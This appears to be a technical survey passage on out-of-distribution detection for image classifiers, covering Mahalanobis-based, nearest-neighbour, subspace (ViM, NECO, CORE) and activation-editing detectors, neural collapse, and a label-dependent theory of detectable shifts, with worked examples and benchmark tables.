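The benefit of relative Mahalanobis distance depends on how much irrelevant variation the features contain. Ren and colleagues found large gains for networks pre-trained on broad data but not yet adapted to the ID classes. With a ViT-B/16 of this kind, the relative distance raised AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 67.2% to 79.9%. After they fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 94.4% and the relative version 93.1%. They suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not separate the classes, so the subtraction has little left to correct.

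Relative distance was also more stable during training. On a benchmark of genetic sequences, the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.2% after 50,000 training steps to 53.1% after 500,000, although the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The AUROC of relative distance rose along with accuracy and ended at 69.0%.

Li and colleagues found that relative Mahalanobis distance helped less on ImageNet-1K. They tested on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from classes in a larger ImageNet collection that do not overlap with the 1,000 training classes. Relative distance improved detection with ResNets, but with ViTs it performed almost the same as plain Mahalanobis distance or slightly worse.

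### Distance to the nearest training examples

Sun and colleagues score inputs without fitting a distribution. They scale every feature vector to length 1, store the vectors of the training set, and measure the Euclidean distance from the test input to its k-th nearest training example. The score is minus that distance. A class can have any shape or number of clusters, because an input only has to be close to k training examples, not to a class mean. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100.

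With 10,000 training points in the two-feature example and no scaling to length 1, the 50th-nearest training point is about 0.05 from a class mean, 0.1 from (0, 0) and 0.8 from (2, 1). Like plain Mahalanobis distance, this detector rejects (2, 1) and accepts (0, 0), because many training points from the edges of the two classes lie near (0, 0).

For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on five OOD datasets, FPR95 averaged 29.2% with nearest neighbours and 37.9% with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance had the lower FPR95 on three of the datasets, including SVHN (9.2% versus 28.0%), but a much higher one on the other two, including Places365 (83.5% versus 47.8%).

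Dropping the Gaussian assumption does not always improve detection. In Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 ImageNet classifiers, average FPR95 was 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 42.5% for Mahalanobis distance, possibly because Euclidean distance weights every direction equally, whereas Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance matrix to adjust for how much the features normally vary. The nearest-neighbour detector must also store and search the training features, although Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images.

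### A better fit can detect worse

A more accurate model of the ID features does not always make a better detector. Li and colleagues found this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They started with the Gaussian model that underlies the Mahalanobis detector and moved its covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which has a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. With each step, the model fitted held-out ID features worse, but its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

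The two-feature example shows how this can happen. With the identity matrix, Mahalanobis distance becomes Euclidean distance, so the squared distance is 1 for (2, 1) and 4 for (0, 0). With the correct covariance, the squared distances were 100 and 4. We cannot choose between the matrices from the ID data alone, because the better choice depends on the OOD inputs. The identity matrix gives the more useful ranking if they resemble (0, 0), even though it describes the ID data badly, while the correct covariance is better if they resemble (2, 1).

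Li and colleagues give an even simpler example. ID inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian centred at 0, and OOD inputs come from one centred at 2, both with variance 1. A model centred at 0 fits the ID data perfectly, and using its density as the score gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes the fit very poor, but the density then falls as the input increases, which raises AUROC to about 92.1%, the highest possible. The perfectly fitted model does worse because it also gives low scores to ID inputs well below 0, where OOD inputs are even rarer than ID ones.

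The identity matrix's advantage on ImageNet does not hold on every benchmark. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against Tiny ImageNet. Maciejewski and colleagues compared Euclidean distance with class-specific, shared and diagonal covariance matrices, and none was best on every benchmark. Adjusting the covariance can also help. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that its adjustment raised the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%.

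### Recent repairs

Müller and Hein traced much of the Mahalanobis detector's unreliability to the length of the feature vectors. In many networks, this length varies far more between and within classes than the Gaussian model predicts, and inputs with short vectors tend to score as in-distribution whether they are or not. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, which explains why the detector can miss them.

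Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means, covariance and distances. For SwinV2-B, this reduced the measure of unequal spread from 0.26 to 0.12. The detector had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 10 of 17 simple synthetic image types without scaling, and on none with it. Across the 44 ImageNet classifiers, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%.

The method did worse than plain Mahalanobis distance on three networks, a ResNet-50 and two ViTs. The feature lengths in those ViTs already roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions, so there was little to correct. Tripling the features, which made every output-based score fail in the earlier example, doesn't change the score after scaling because the vector's direction stays the same. But scaling also removes any information contained in the vector's length.

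Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add the distances to the other classes. An ID input is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, while an OOD input tends to have more similar distances to all of them. Their score, also computed from features of length 1, is

S(x) = −min_c D_c(h) + α · (variance of D_c(h) across classes).

Without the scaling, the squared distances in the two-feature example are 0 and 16 at the class mean (2, 0), 100 and 116 at (2, 1), and 4 and 4 at (0, 0). The variances of these pairs are 64, 64 and 0. With α = 0.1, the scores are 6.4, −93.6 and −4, so both unfamiliar points now score well below the class mean. Relative to the class mean, the smaller variance lowers the score of (0, 0), and the larger nearest distance lowers the score of (2, 1).

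Kim and Yoon compared the detectors on ImageNet-1K, averaging over five OOD datasets and three networks (ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B):

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.75% | 66.41% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.24% | 62.86% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.36% | 63.07% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.75% | 47.42% |
| MahaVar | 88.64% | 44.74% |

Most of the improvement over plain Mahalanobis distance comes from scaling the features. The variance alone has an AUROC of only 59.9%. Kim and Yoon explain its contribution by neural collapse, in which class means spread evenly apart. At least 999 features are needed to space 1,000 class means perfectly evenly. The gain in AUROC over Mahalanobis++ was about 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which have more features than that, and 0.3 points on ViT-B, which has 768. Kim and Yoon chose α on validation data that included OOD images, but on ResNet-50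 a version without α did about as well.

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) replaces the Gaussian model with the Vendi score, a measure of diversity. Applied to feature vectors of length 1, the score acts as an effective count of distinct directions. It is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and n if they are split equally among n perpendicular directions. An input is novel to a class if adding it would increase the diversity of that class.

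In the version that Pasarkar and Dieng use within classes, an input adds more diversity when its average squared cosine similarity to the training examples of the class is lower. Cosine similarity is the product hᵀh′ of two vectors of length 1. To save time, they keep only the main direction of each class, which is usually close to the direction of its mean. They then sum the novelty over the most probable classes, giving more weight to classes with higher softmax probabilities, and sometimes subtract a similar term for the whole training set.

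On ImageNet-1K, averaged over three networks, the Vendi method had an FPR95 of 39.0% and an AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 45.1% and 86.8% for relative Mahalanobis distance on features of length 1. On ResNet-50, it took 0.78 milliseconds per image, including running the network, compared with 64.7 milliseconds for relative Mahalanobis distance. Computing the class directions from only 1% of the training images left AUROC almost unchanged, so the method does not need the large sample that a full covariance matrix requires.

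The Vendi method has three settings, which Pasarkar and Dieng chose using ID images and random noise, without real OOD images. Part of its advantage may come from the softmax weights. When they added similar weights to relative Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC on ViT-B/16 was 88.4%, compared with 87.5% for the Vendi method. On ResNet-50, the Vendi method remained ahead, at 89.3% versus 88.1%.

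## Subspaces and activation patterns in the last hidden layer

Training arranges the features of the known classes in a regular pattern that occupies only part of the feature space. Some detectors measure how well an input's features fit this pattern. Others change activations that seem abnormal and then compute the usual energy score.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described the pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It emerges when training continues after the classifier already labels all its training data correctly. Let m_c be the mean feature vector of class c minus the mean over all classes. Kim and Yoon list four tendencies:

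- The features of each class gather at the class mean, so the spread within classes shrinks towards zero.
- The vectors m_c approach equal lengths and equal angles to each other.
- The weight vector of each class, which is its row of W, turns towards m_c.
- The classifier's choice comes to match the class with the nearest mean.

The angle follows from the fact that the vectors m_c add up to zero. If each has length R, the dot product of m_1 with this sum is

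R² + (K − 1) R² cos θ = 0,

so cos θ = −1/(K − 1). Three class means are 120° apart, ten are about 96° apart, and 1,000 are almost perpendicular. Since each m_c is minus the sum of the others, K class means span at most K − 1 dimensions. If the 512 features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 collapsed completely, they would vary in only nine directions.

Real networks collapse only partly. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found about 28 times as much variance in the main subspace as in all other directions together, in a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

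A centred feature vector h is the sum of h_in, which lies in the subspace spanned by the class means, and a remainder h_out. ID inputs should have a large h_in and a small h_out. An OOD input might have a small h_in because it resembles no class, or a large h_out because it activates directions that the known classes hardly use.

If the weight vectors lie in the class subspace, W h_out = 0, so h_out has no effect on the logits and no output-based score can use it. In 2020, Cook, Zare and Gader showed that a classifier can remain highly confident on images distorted until they resemble no training image, when the distortion changes the features only in directions that don't affect the logits.

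For a small example, take a network with three features and three classes. The weight vectors are (2, 0, 0), (−1, 1.73, 0) and (−1, −1.73, 0), there are no constants, and the overall mean is zero. The class subspace consists of the first two features. Compare an ID vector and an OOD vector:

| | ID: (2, 1, 0.5) | OOD: (2, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| h_in | (2, 1, 0), length 2.24 | (2, 1, 0), length 2.24 |
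| h_out | (0, 0, 0.5), length 0.5 | (0, 0, 2), length 2 |
| Logits | 4, −0.27, −3.73 | 4, −0.27, −3.73 |
| Energy score | 4.01 | 4.01 |

The logits are identical, so only h_out distinguishes the two inputs.

### ViM

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, subtracts the length of h_out from the energy score:

ViM = energy − α · (length of h_out).

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the constants b drop out of the logits. It then finds the directions in which the training features are largest and assigns the top 1,000 to h_in if the network has more than 1,500 features, or the top 512 otherwise. The factor α is the average top logit of the training inputs divided by the average length of their h_out, which puts the two terms on the same scale.

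An equivalent version of ViM, which explains its name, treats α times the length of h_out as the logit of an additional class, "none of these", and uses the softmax probability of that class as the OOD score. ViM obtains this logit without any OOD examples.

Suppose the training averages in the small example are 4 for the top logit and 0.5 for the length of h_out, so α = 4/0.5 = 8. The ID vector then scores 4.01 − 4 = 0.01, and the OOD vector scores 4.01 − 16 = −11.99.

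Wang and colleagues compared AUROC on BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K:

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of four OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.1% | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Length of h_out alone | 97.7% | 76.8% | 84.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.3% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| ViM | 98.9% | 89.3% | 90.9% |

The length of h_out works very well on Textures and poorly on iNaturalist. It averaged 8.16 on Textures and 4.65 on iNaturalist, the lowest of the four OOD datasets. Photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals evidently activate much the same directions as those in ImageNet-1K. Combining the two terms worked better than either alone on every dataset. On a ViT-B/16, where Mahalanobis distance already had an average AUROC of 96.0%, ViM's was only 0.2 points higher.

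### NECO and the angle to the predicted class

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, use the share of the feature vector that lies in the main subspace:

NECO = (length of h_in) / (length of h).

In the small example, the ratio is 2.24/2.29 = 0.98 for the ID vector and 2.24/3 = 0.75 for the OOD vector. Multiplying all features by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. But for transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the largest logit, so the score again depends on the overall level of the features.

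Ben Ammar and colleagues justify the ratio by observing that, as a CIFAR-10 classifier trained, the mean feature vector of an OOD dataset, either CIFAR-100 or SVHN, became closer to perpendicular to the class means. They prove that if it becomes exactly perpendicular and the ID features collapse, NECO is zero at the OOD mean and above zero for ID inputs. The proof does not cover individual OOD inputs, as they acknowledge. If half the OOD features were at m_1 and half at −m_1, their mean would be zero, but each would lie in the class subspace and have the highest possible ratio.

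On a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1K, average AUROC was 94.1% for NECO, 93.6% for ViM and 93.0% for MaxLogit. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO reached 88.6% against SVHN, compared with 77.3% for MSP. Against CIFAR-10, NECO reached only 70.3% and ViM 67.6%, both below the 75.4% for MSP. As with iNaturalist, measuring what falls outside the subspace helps least when the OOD images resemble the training images.

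Liu and Qin use the weight vector of the predicted class in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023). Under complete collapse, the centred features of an ID input would point in exactly the same direction as this vector, w. Their detector therefore scores inputs by the angle between h and w, whose cosine is

cos θ = (w · h) / (length of w × length of h).

In the small example, the cosine is 0.87 for the ID vector and 0.67 for the OOD vector. The angle does not depend on the length of h, so Liu and Qin add a filter based on that length. In Kim and Yoon's comparison on ImageNet-1K, the average AUROC over three networks was 83.9% without the filter, 85.2% with it, and 85.9% for ViM.

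### CORE

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, also start from the weight vector of the predicted class, but score what remains after removing the component along it:

h_par = ((w · h) / (w · w)) w,

h_perp = h − h_par.

If collapse were complete, h_perp would be zero for every ID input. In practice some of it remains, and Yang and colleagues found that within a class it tends to point in a consistent direction. They average h_perp over training inputs of each class and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction u_c. CORE adds two numbers, each standardised by its mean and standard deviation on training data:

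CORE = standardised energy + standardised cosine between h_perp and u_c,

where c is the predicted class.

In the small example, the network assigns both vectors to the class with weights (2, 0, 0). Removing the component along these weights leaves (0, 1, 0.5) for the ID vector and (0, 1, 2) for the OOD vector. If u_c is (0, 1, 0), their cosines with u_c are 0.89 and 0.45.

The predicted class's logit does not depend on h_perp, which Yang and colleagues describe as the part that the classifier discards. But h_perp can affect the other logits and therefore the energy score. In the example, the second feature belongs to h_perp and changes the logits of the other two classes. Although h_par and h_perp are perpendicular, the two terms do not necessarily fail independently. In the two tests for which Yang and colleagues plotted both terms, their correlations were 0.30 and 0.40, which is low enough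 for a combination to help. Averaged over two CIFAR-100 and three ImageNet-1K classifiers, AUROC was 80.6% for energy alone, 81.3% for the cosine alone and 84.9% for CORE, which combines them. Mahalanobis++ had 83.6% and ViM 81.6%.

For the ImageNet classifiers, every detector in this comparison had only about 13 training images per class. CORE needs little data because it estimates a single direction per class, but the shortage hurt some of its competitors. On ViT-B/16, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 44.8% with this sample and 77.8% with the full training set. CORE's lead does not depend on the shortage, though, since it averaged 87.2% on the three ImageNet classifiers with the small sample, while Mahalanobis++ averaged 86.3% with all the data.

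CORE was weaker on CIFAR-100. On a ResNet-18, it had an average AUROC of 82.1%, compared with 87.7% for ComboOOD, which combines Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, CORE (77.4%) did worse than the energy score alone (79.2%). Yang and colleagues attribute such results to OOD images so close to the known classes that their h_perp points in the same direction as that of images from those classes.

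### Editing activations before the energy score

Unlike the detectors above, some methods edit the feature vector, or the weights that multiply it, and compute the energy score from the resulting logits. One of them is ReAct, the cap on high activations that improved the energy score on ConvNeXt-B. Here h_i denotes a single activation.

- ReAct (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) replaces h_i with min(h_i, t). The cap t is a high percentile of the activations on training data, often the 90th. The method assumes that OOD inputs produce a few abnormally large activations.
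- DICE (Sun and Li, 2022) edits the weights. Feature i contributes its weight times h_i to the logit of a class. DICE keeps the weights with the largest average contributions on training data and sets the others to zero, on the assumption that small contributions are mostly noise.
- ASH (Djurisic and colleagues, 2023) sets all activations below a chosen percentile of the input's own activations to zero. The version called ASH-P stops there, while ASH-S also multiplies the remaining activations by exp(r).
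- SCALE (Xu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies all activations by exp(r) and removes none.

In ASH-S and SCALE, r is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of those above the percentile, a ratio like the one in Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic's logit scaling. More concentrated activation again gives a smaller multiplier, so both methods rely on activation being more concentrated for OOD inputs.

Suppose an ID input has the activations (3, 3, 2, 1, 1) and an OOD input has (8, 2, 1, 0, 0). The top class has a weight of 1 for every feature, and the other logits are low enough to ignore, so the energy score is the sum of the activations. ReAct caps activations at 4, and ASH and SCALE use a percentile threshold that only the two largest activations of each input exceed.

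For SCALE, the ID input has r = 10/6 = 1.67, so its activations are multiplied by 5.29. The OOD input has r = 11/10 = 1.1, so its activations are multiplied by only 3.00.

| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy without editing | 10 | 11 |
| ReAct | 10 | 7 |
| ASH-P | 6 | 10 |
| ASH-S | 31.8 | 30.0 |
| SCALE | 52.9 | 33.0 |

ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE correct the ranking, while pruning alone makes it worse because the OOD input has most of its activation in the two features that remain. If the labels are swapped, so that the ID input has the concentrated activation, the unedited energy score ranks the pair correctly, 11 to 10, and SCALE reverses the order.

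Both situations occur in practice. Guglielmo and Masana sorted the activations of each input from largest to smallest and compared the averages at each rank. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the largest activations were higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they were lower. The results of editing differ accordingly, as these average AUROCs show:

| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 |
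|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.0% | 80.2% | 84.0% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| ReAct | 89.3% | 80.5% | 87.2% | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| DICE | 82.3% | 79.8% | 83.8% | 58.1% | 75.5% |
| ASH-S | 82.9% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| SCALE | 85.2% | 81.3% | 90.4% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Ranked activation shift | 90.2% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% |

SCALE gained 6.4 points over energy on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and lost 4.8 on CIFAR-10. According to Xu and colleagues, if activations follow a Gaussian distribution with negative values set to zero, and their mean divided by their standard deviation is higher for ID inputs, then scaling helps and pruning hurts at some percentile. If the ratio is lower for ID inputs, the effects reverse.

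Guglielmo and Masana measured the ratio in four standard OpenOOD set-ups and found that the condition failed in three. SCALE still beat plain energy in three of the four, so the condition does not fully predict the outcome. They had tuned the percentile on held-out OOD data, which may have selected a value at which scaling still helped.

A more basic problem is that r can stop measuring how concentrated the activation is when some activations are negative. ResNets set negative activations to zero in the last hidden layer, but ConvNeXt and ViT do not. If the activations are (3, −2, −2) and only the first is above the percentile, r is −1/3, and SCALE shrinks the features instead of enlarging them. ASH-S on ViT-B/16 had an AUROC of 22.7%, far worse than guessing.

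ReAct does not depend on such a ratio and improved energy on both ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16. But on RepVGG, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1K, Wang and colleagues found an average AUROC of 49.1% for ReAct and 76.4% for unedited energy. DICE is also inconsistent. Peng and colleagues measured 90.8% for DICE and 82.6% for energy on a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100, but Guglielmo and Masana measured 43.3% for DICE and 76.8% for energy on an ImageNet EfficientNet-B0.

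### Ranked activation shift

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, ranked activation shift, replaces every activation with the average training activation at the same rank. It computes these averages by sorting the activations of each training input and averaging across inputs at each rank. A test input's largest activation is then replaced with the average largest activation, its second-largest with the average second-largest, and so on. The order of the features stays the same, but all inputs now have the same set of activation values. The method works with negative activations and has no settings to tune.

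If the typical values are (3, 3, 2, 1, 1), both inputs in the earlier example get these activations and a score of 10. The method cannot separate them because the top class gives every feature the same weight. In a real network the weights differ, so the score depends on whether an input's strongest features have large weights for some class.

Across eight combinations of network and training data, ranked activation shift had the lowest FPR95 of the compared editing methods in seven and the highest AUROC in five. The competing methods used their best settings. Classification accuracy barely changed. On ResNet-50, for example, it fell from 76.17% to 76.04%. The same replacement also improved detection with Mahalanobis distance. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it reduced FPR95 from 79.5% to 50.0%, while scaling features to length 1 reduced it only to 72.9%.

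Guglielmo and Masana also tested lowering and raising activations separately. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, lowering only the activations above the typical values improved AUROC by 2.0 points, raising only those below them improved it by 2.2, and doing both improved it by 2.9. Abnormally low activations therefore also hurt detection.

The improvement in the ImageNet test came from a narrower spread of energy scores, which reduced the overlap between ID and OOD inputs. The standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 for ID inputs and from 2.5 to 1.9 for OOD inputs. The average scores moved slightly closer together, falling from 17.2 to 16.9 for ID inputs and rising from 12.3 to 12.6 for OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC rose by only 0.2 points, and AUROC against SVHN fell by 3.0 points.

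### Why moving features towards the known classes can fail

Moving an input's features towards the known classes before scoring it brings OOD inputs closer to those classes, as well as the ID inputs that should fit one of them. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied when this step helps. In their model, a feature vector of length 1 moves step by step towards stored training examples. Its score is the highest similarity to any class that it reaches along the way, so moving it cannot lower its score.

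AUROC can fall nevertheless. Suppose an ID input scores 0.80 and an OOD input 0.70. If the movement adds 0.05 to the ID score and 0.20 to the OOD score, the order reverses. Ignoring ties,

change in AUROC = (share of pairs corrected) − (share of pairs spoiled).

This equation applies to any edit, including ReAct and SCALE, although Wang and Xiao did not test those methods. They also prove that no edit can guarantee an improvement for all data. If an edit preserves the order of every pair of inputs, AUROC stays the same. If it reverses the order of any pair, it lowers AUROC for some ID and OOD distributions, for example when all ID data consist of the input that originally scored higher and all OOD data consist of the other.

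In their main experiment, Wang and Xiao chose a movement rule on ImageNet-1K, where it raised AUROC on held-out validation data from 71.8% to 72.9%. The rule lowered AUROC by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset. In all nine runs on these datasets, it spoiled more pairs than it corrected. None of the 20,205 paths they checked changed which class a feature was most similar to, so the losses did not come from features moving from one class to another.

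For a small enough edit, only pairs with nearly equal scores can change order. Wang and Xiao therefore suggest checking how an edit changes the closest pairs instead of the average score. In a separate experiment, the average change among the closest 5% of pairs correctly predicted whether AUROC would rise or fall in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs predicted the wrong direction on all three datasets to which they transferred the edit. The AUROC changes were small, averaging at most about 0.2 points for any dataset and network. The check also requires some OOD examples, and its result may differ for other OOD data.

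### Does neural collapse help detection?

Researchers disagree about whether more neural collapse improves OOD detection. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), cited by Ben Ammar and colleagues, found that more collapsed networks detect OOD inputs better. Kim and Yoon add a theoretical reason by proving that, with enough collapse, the variance of class distances that MahaVar uses is higher for ID inputs than for any OOD input that points far enough away from all the class means.

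Peng and colleagues argue that collapse hides simple, obvious shifts, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of everyday objects. Nearly all the variation in ID features is inside the class subspace, so differences within that subspace dominate the distance to the nearest training example. Suppose the distance from a typical ID input to its nearest neighbour has a component of 0.30 inside the subspace and 0.02 outside it. An OOD input with components of 0.30 and 0.10 is five times as far away outside the subspace, but its total distance is only 0.316, compared with 0.301 for the ID input.

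D-KNN addresses this by computing nearest-neighbour distances separately inside and outside the main subspace, standardising each on ID data, and averaging them. If the outside distance for ID inputs has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a value of 0.10 is eight standard deviations above the mean.

D-KNN lowered the average FPR95 of nearest neighbours on all three CIFAR-100 classifiers that Peng and colleagues tested, for example from 36.8% to 26.7% on a WideResNet. The results for MNIST digits, their main example of a simple shift, are less consistent with the explanation. FPR95 on the three classifiers was as follows:

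| Detector | WideResNet | DenseNet-101 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.01% | 62.9% | 19.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 31.3% | 1.6% | 83.5% |
| D-KNN | 2.3% | 5.5% | 54.9% |
| ViM | 97.0% | 41.5% | 96.9% |

On the WideResNet, the energy score detected almost every digit using only the logits, so digits and ID images differed within the class subspace. ViM, which explicitly weights h_out, missed nearly all of them. On DenseNet-101, separating the subspaces made nearest-neighbour detection slightly worse. The failures thus depend on the combination of network and score, and collapse alone does not explain them.

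Peng and colleagues also treat CIFAR-100 images with added noise as OOD, although noise is a covariate shift. For Gaussian noise, D-KNN had an AUROC of 94.9%, ordinary nearest neighbours 93.4% and MSP 79.7%, so most of D-KNN's gain over MSP came from using nearest-neighbour distances.

Their theory predicts that collapse helps a suitable detector. They prove that D-KNN's error disappears as the spread of ID distances shrinks to zero, provided that the average OOD distance stays larger than the average ID distance by at least a fixed amount. The disagreement depends on whether this condition holds, because collapse describes the features of the training classes and does not determine where those of unfamiliar inputs end up. If unfamiliar inputs' features stay away from the class means, tighter clusters make them easier to detect. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, the classifier of aeroplanes,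 cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats. Shrinking the cat cluster would not separate the two if the dogs also moved towards the cat mean.

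## How the choice of labels limits what can be detected

The labels used in training partly determine what features a classifier gives an unfamiliar input. A classifier that isn't trained to distinguish two kinds of input may give both the same features. Long and colleagues developed this idea into a theory. They identify directions that a classifier stops using as it trains, and predict that detectors will miss any shift confined to those directions.

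### The semantic difference space

The theory starts with a linear classifier that works directly on an input vector x and has no hidden layers. The inputs of class i follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_i and a variance of 1 in every direction. The semantic difference space S contains every direction that combines differences between class means:

S = span(μ_1 − μ_2, μ_2 − μ_3, …, μ_(K−1) − μ_K).

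The directions perpendicular to S form the covariate space C. S resembles the class subspace of neural collapse, but it lies in input space rather than feature space. For example, if four classes have means (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2), the means differ only in the first two coordinates, so those two span S and the last two span C.

S depends on the labels as well as the data. For example, the background of a photograph belongs to C if the classifier labels objects, but to S if it labels scenes.

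### Why training removes the other directions

Let x_j be a coordinate in C, and w_ij its weight in the logit of class i. The gradient of the training loss with respect to this weight is

gradient = average of (p_i − y_i) x_j + λ w_ij.

Here p_i is the predicted probability of class i, y_i is 1 for inputs of class i and 0 for others, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The argument has four steps:

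1. All classes have the same mean c_j in this coordinate, so x_j is independent of the label. With K equally common classes, the average of y_i x_j is c_j/K.
2. If the average of p_i is also 1/K, the average of p_i x_j is c_j/K plus the covariance of p_i and x_j. The two c_j/K terms cancel, so the gradient is Cov(p_i, x_j) + λ w_ij.
3. With a positive weight, a higher x_j raises the logit of class i, so the covariance is probably positive too. Long and colleagues assume that it always has the same sign as the weight. Both terms of the gradient then have that sign.
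4. Gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient, and therefore towards zero. With a small learning rate η, each step multiplies its size by at most √(1 − ηλ), so it shrinks to nothing.

After convergence, the logits depend only on the part of x that lies in S. If an OOD class and a known class have the same mean within S and the same variance, their logits have the same distribution, so no output-based score can separate the two classes, however far apart they are in C.

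Equal variance in every direction is a strong assumption. Suppose two classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and within each class both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. S contains only the first feature, but the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_2) = (2.67, −1.33), as in the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector. The classifier uses the second feature to cancel some of the variation in the first, so it also responds to shifts in the second feature, which is outside S.

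The theorem also covers only the classifier's outputs. A detector that measured distances between the input vectors could still find a shift in C.

### The weaker result for nonlinear networks

A second theorem allows the classifier f to be nonlinear. It divides the input variables into those that affect the correct class scores and those that do not. For a variable c_j of the second kind, in a region where it ranges from a to b,

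|∂f/∂c_j| ≤ 4ε / (p · P · k · (b − a)²).

Here ε is an upper limit on the average loss, p is a lower limit on the density of c_j in the region, P is the probability that an ID input falls in the region, and k is a constant that depends on the loss function. As the loss approaches zero, the output stops responding to c_j.

The theorem assumes that the input variables are independent, which pixels are not, and that the slope of f along c_j is constant throughout the region. It also guarantees little where training data are scarce. Suppose ε = 0.01, k = 1 and b − a = 2. If c_j is spread evenly over a region that contains all the ID data, p is 0.5, P is 1, and the slope is at most 0.02. If the region contains only 0.2% of the data, p is 0.001, P is 0.002, and the limit on the slope rises to 5,000. OOD inputs often fall in such sparse regions. Long and colleagues describe the theorem as a conceptual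 extension of the linear case.

### A test on synthetic data

Long and colleagues tested the linear theory on the four classes above, with 1,000 training points per class. They randomly rotated the data so that S did not line up with particular coordinates. The ID test inputs came from the class with mean (2, 2, 2, 2). The last column below gives the AUROC of an ideal detector that knows both distributions, calculated from the distance between their means.

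| OOD mean, before rotation | MSP | Energy | Ideal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2), no shift | 51.6% | 49.8% | 50% |
| (2, 2, −2, 2), shift in C | 51.4% | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| (2, 2, −2, −2), shift in C | 50.5% | 50.5% | over 99.9% |
| (0, 2, 2, 2), shift in S | 78.4% | 75.2% | 92.1% |
| (0, 2, −2, 2), shift in both | 78.6% | 73.2% | 99.9% |
| (0, 2, −2, −2), shift in both | 79.5% | 73.7% | over 99.9% |

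Both scores missed even the largest shift in C, which an ideal detector would catch almost every time. Adding a shift in C to one in S also made little difference.

These scores can detect OOD inputs only if there is a shift in S, but not every shift in S is enough. The OOD mean (0, 2) lies halfway between two class means, where the classifier is unsure. If the OOD mean were (6, 2) instead, the classifier would be more confident on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, and MSP would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

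### The same images with different labels

DomainNet is a collection of pictures of several hundred kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings, clip art and quick line drawings. Long and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 300 kinds of object in five styles. They trained one set to classify the object and another to classify the style, using the same images. They left 50 kinds of object and one style out of training.

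When the Quickdraw drawings were the style left out of training, MSP detected new objects with an AUROC of 75.1% for classifiers trained on object labels and 51.4% for those trained on style labels. Across 15 detectors, including five that change the training, the AUROC ranged from 63.1% to 75.8% with object labels and from 49.3% to 52.4% with style labels. The style classifiers had only five classes, while the object classifiers had 300, which may account for some of the gap.

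The results for new styles fit the theory less well. Long and colleagues repeated the test with infographics and clip art as the absent style:

| Score | Quickdraw: object labels | Quickdraw: style labels | Infographics: object labels | Infographics: style labels | Clip art: object labels | Clip art: style labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.4% | 94.8% | 76.2% | 82.4% | 53.0% | 84.5% |
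| ODIN | 93.8% | 96.0% | 63.7% | 50.9% | 47.0% | 60.3% |
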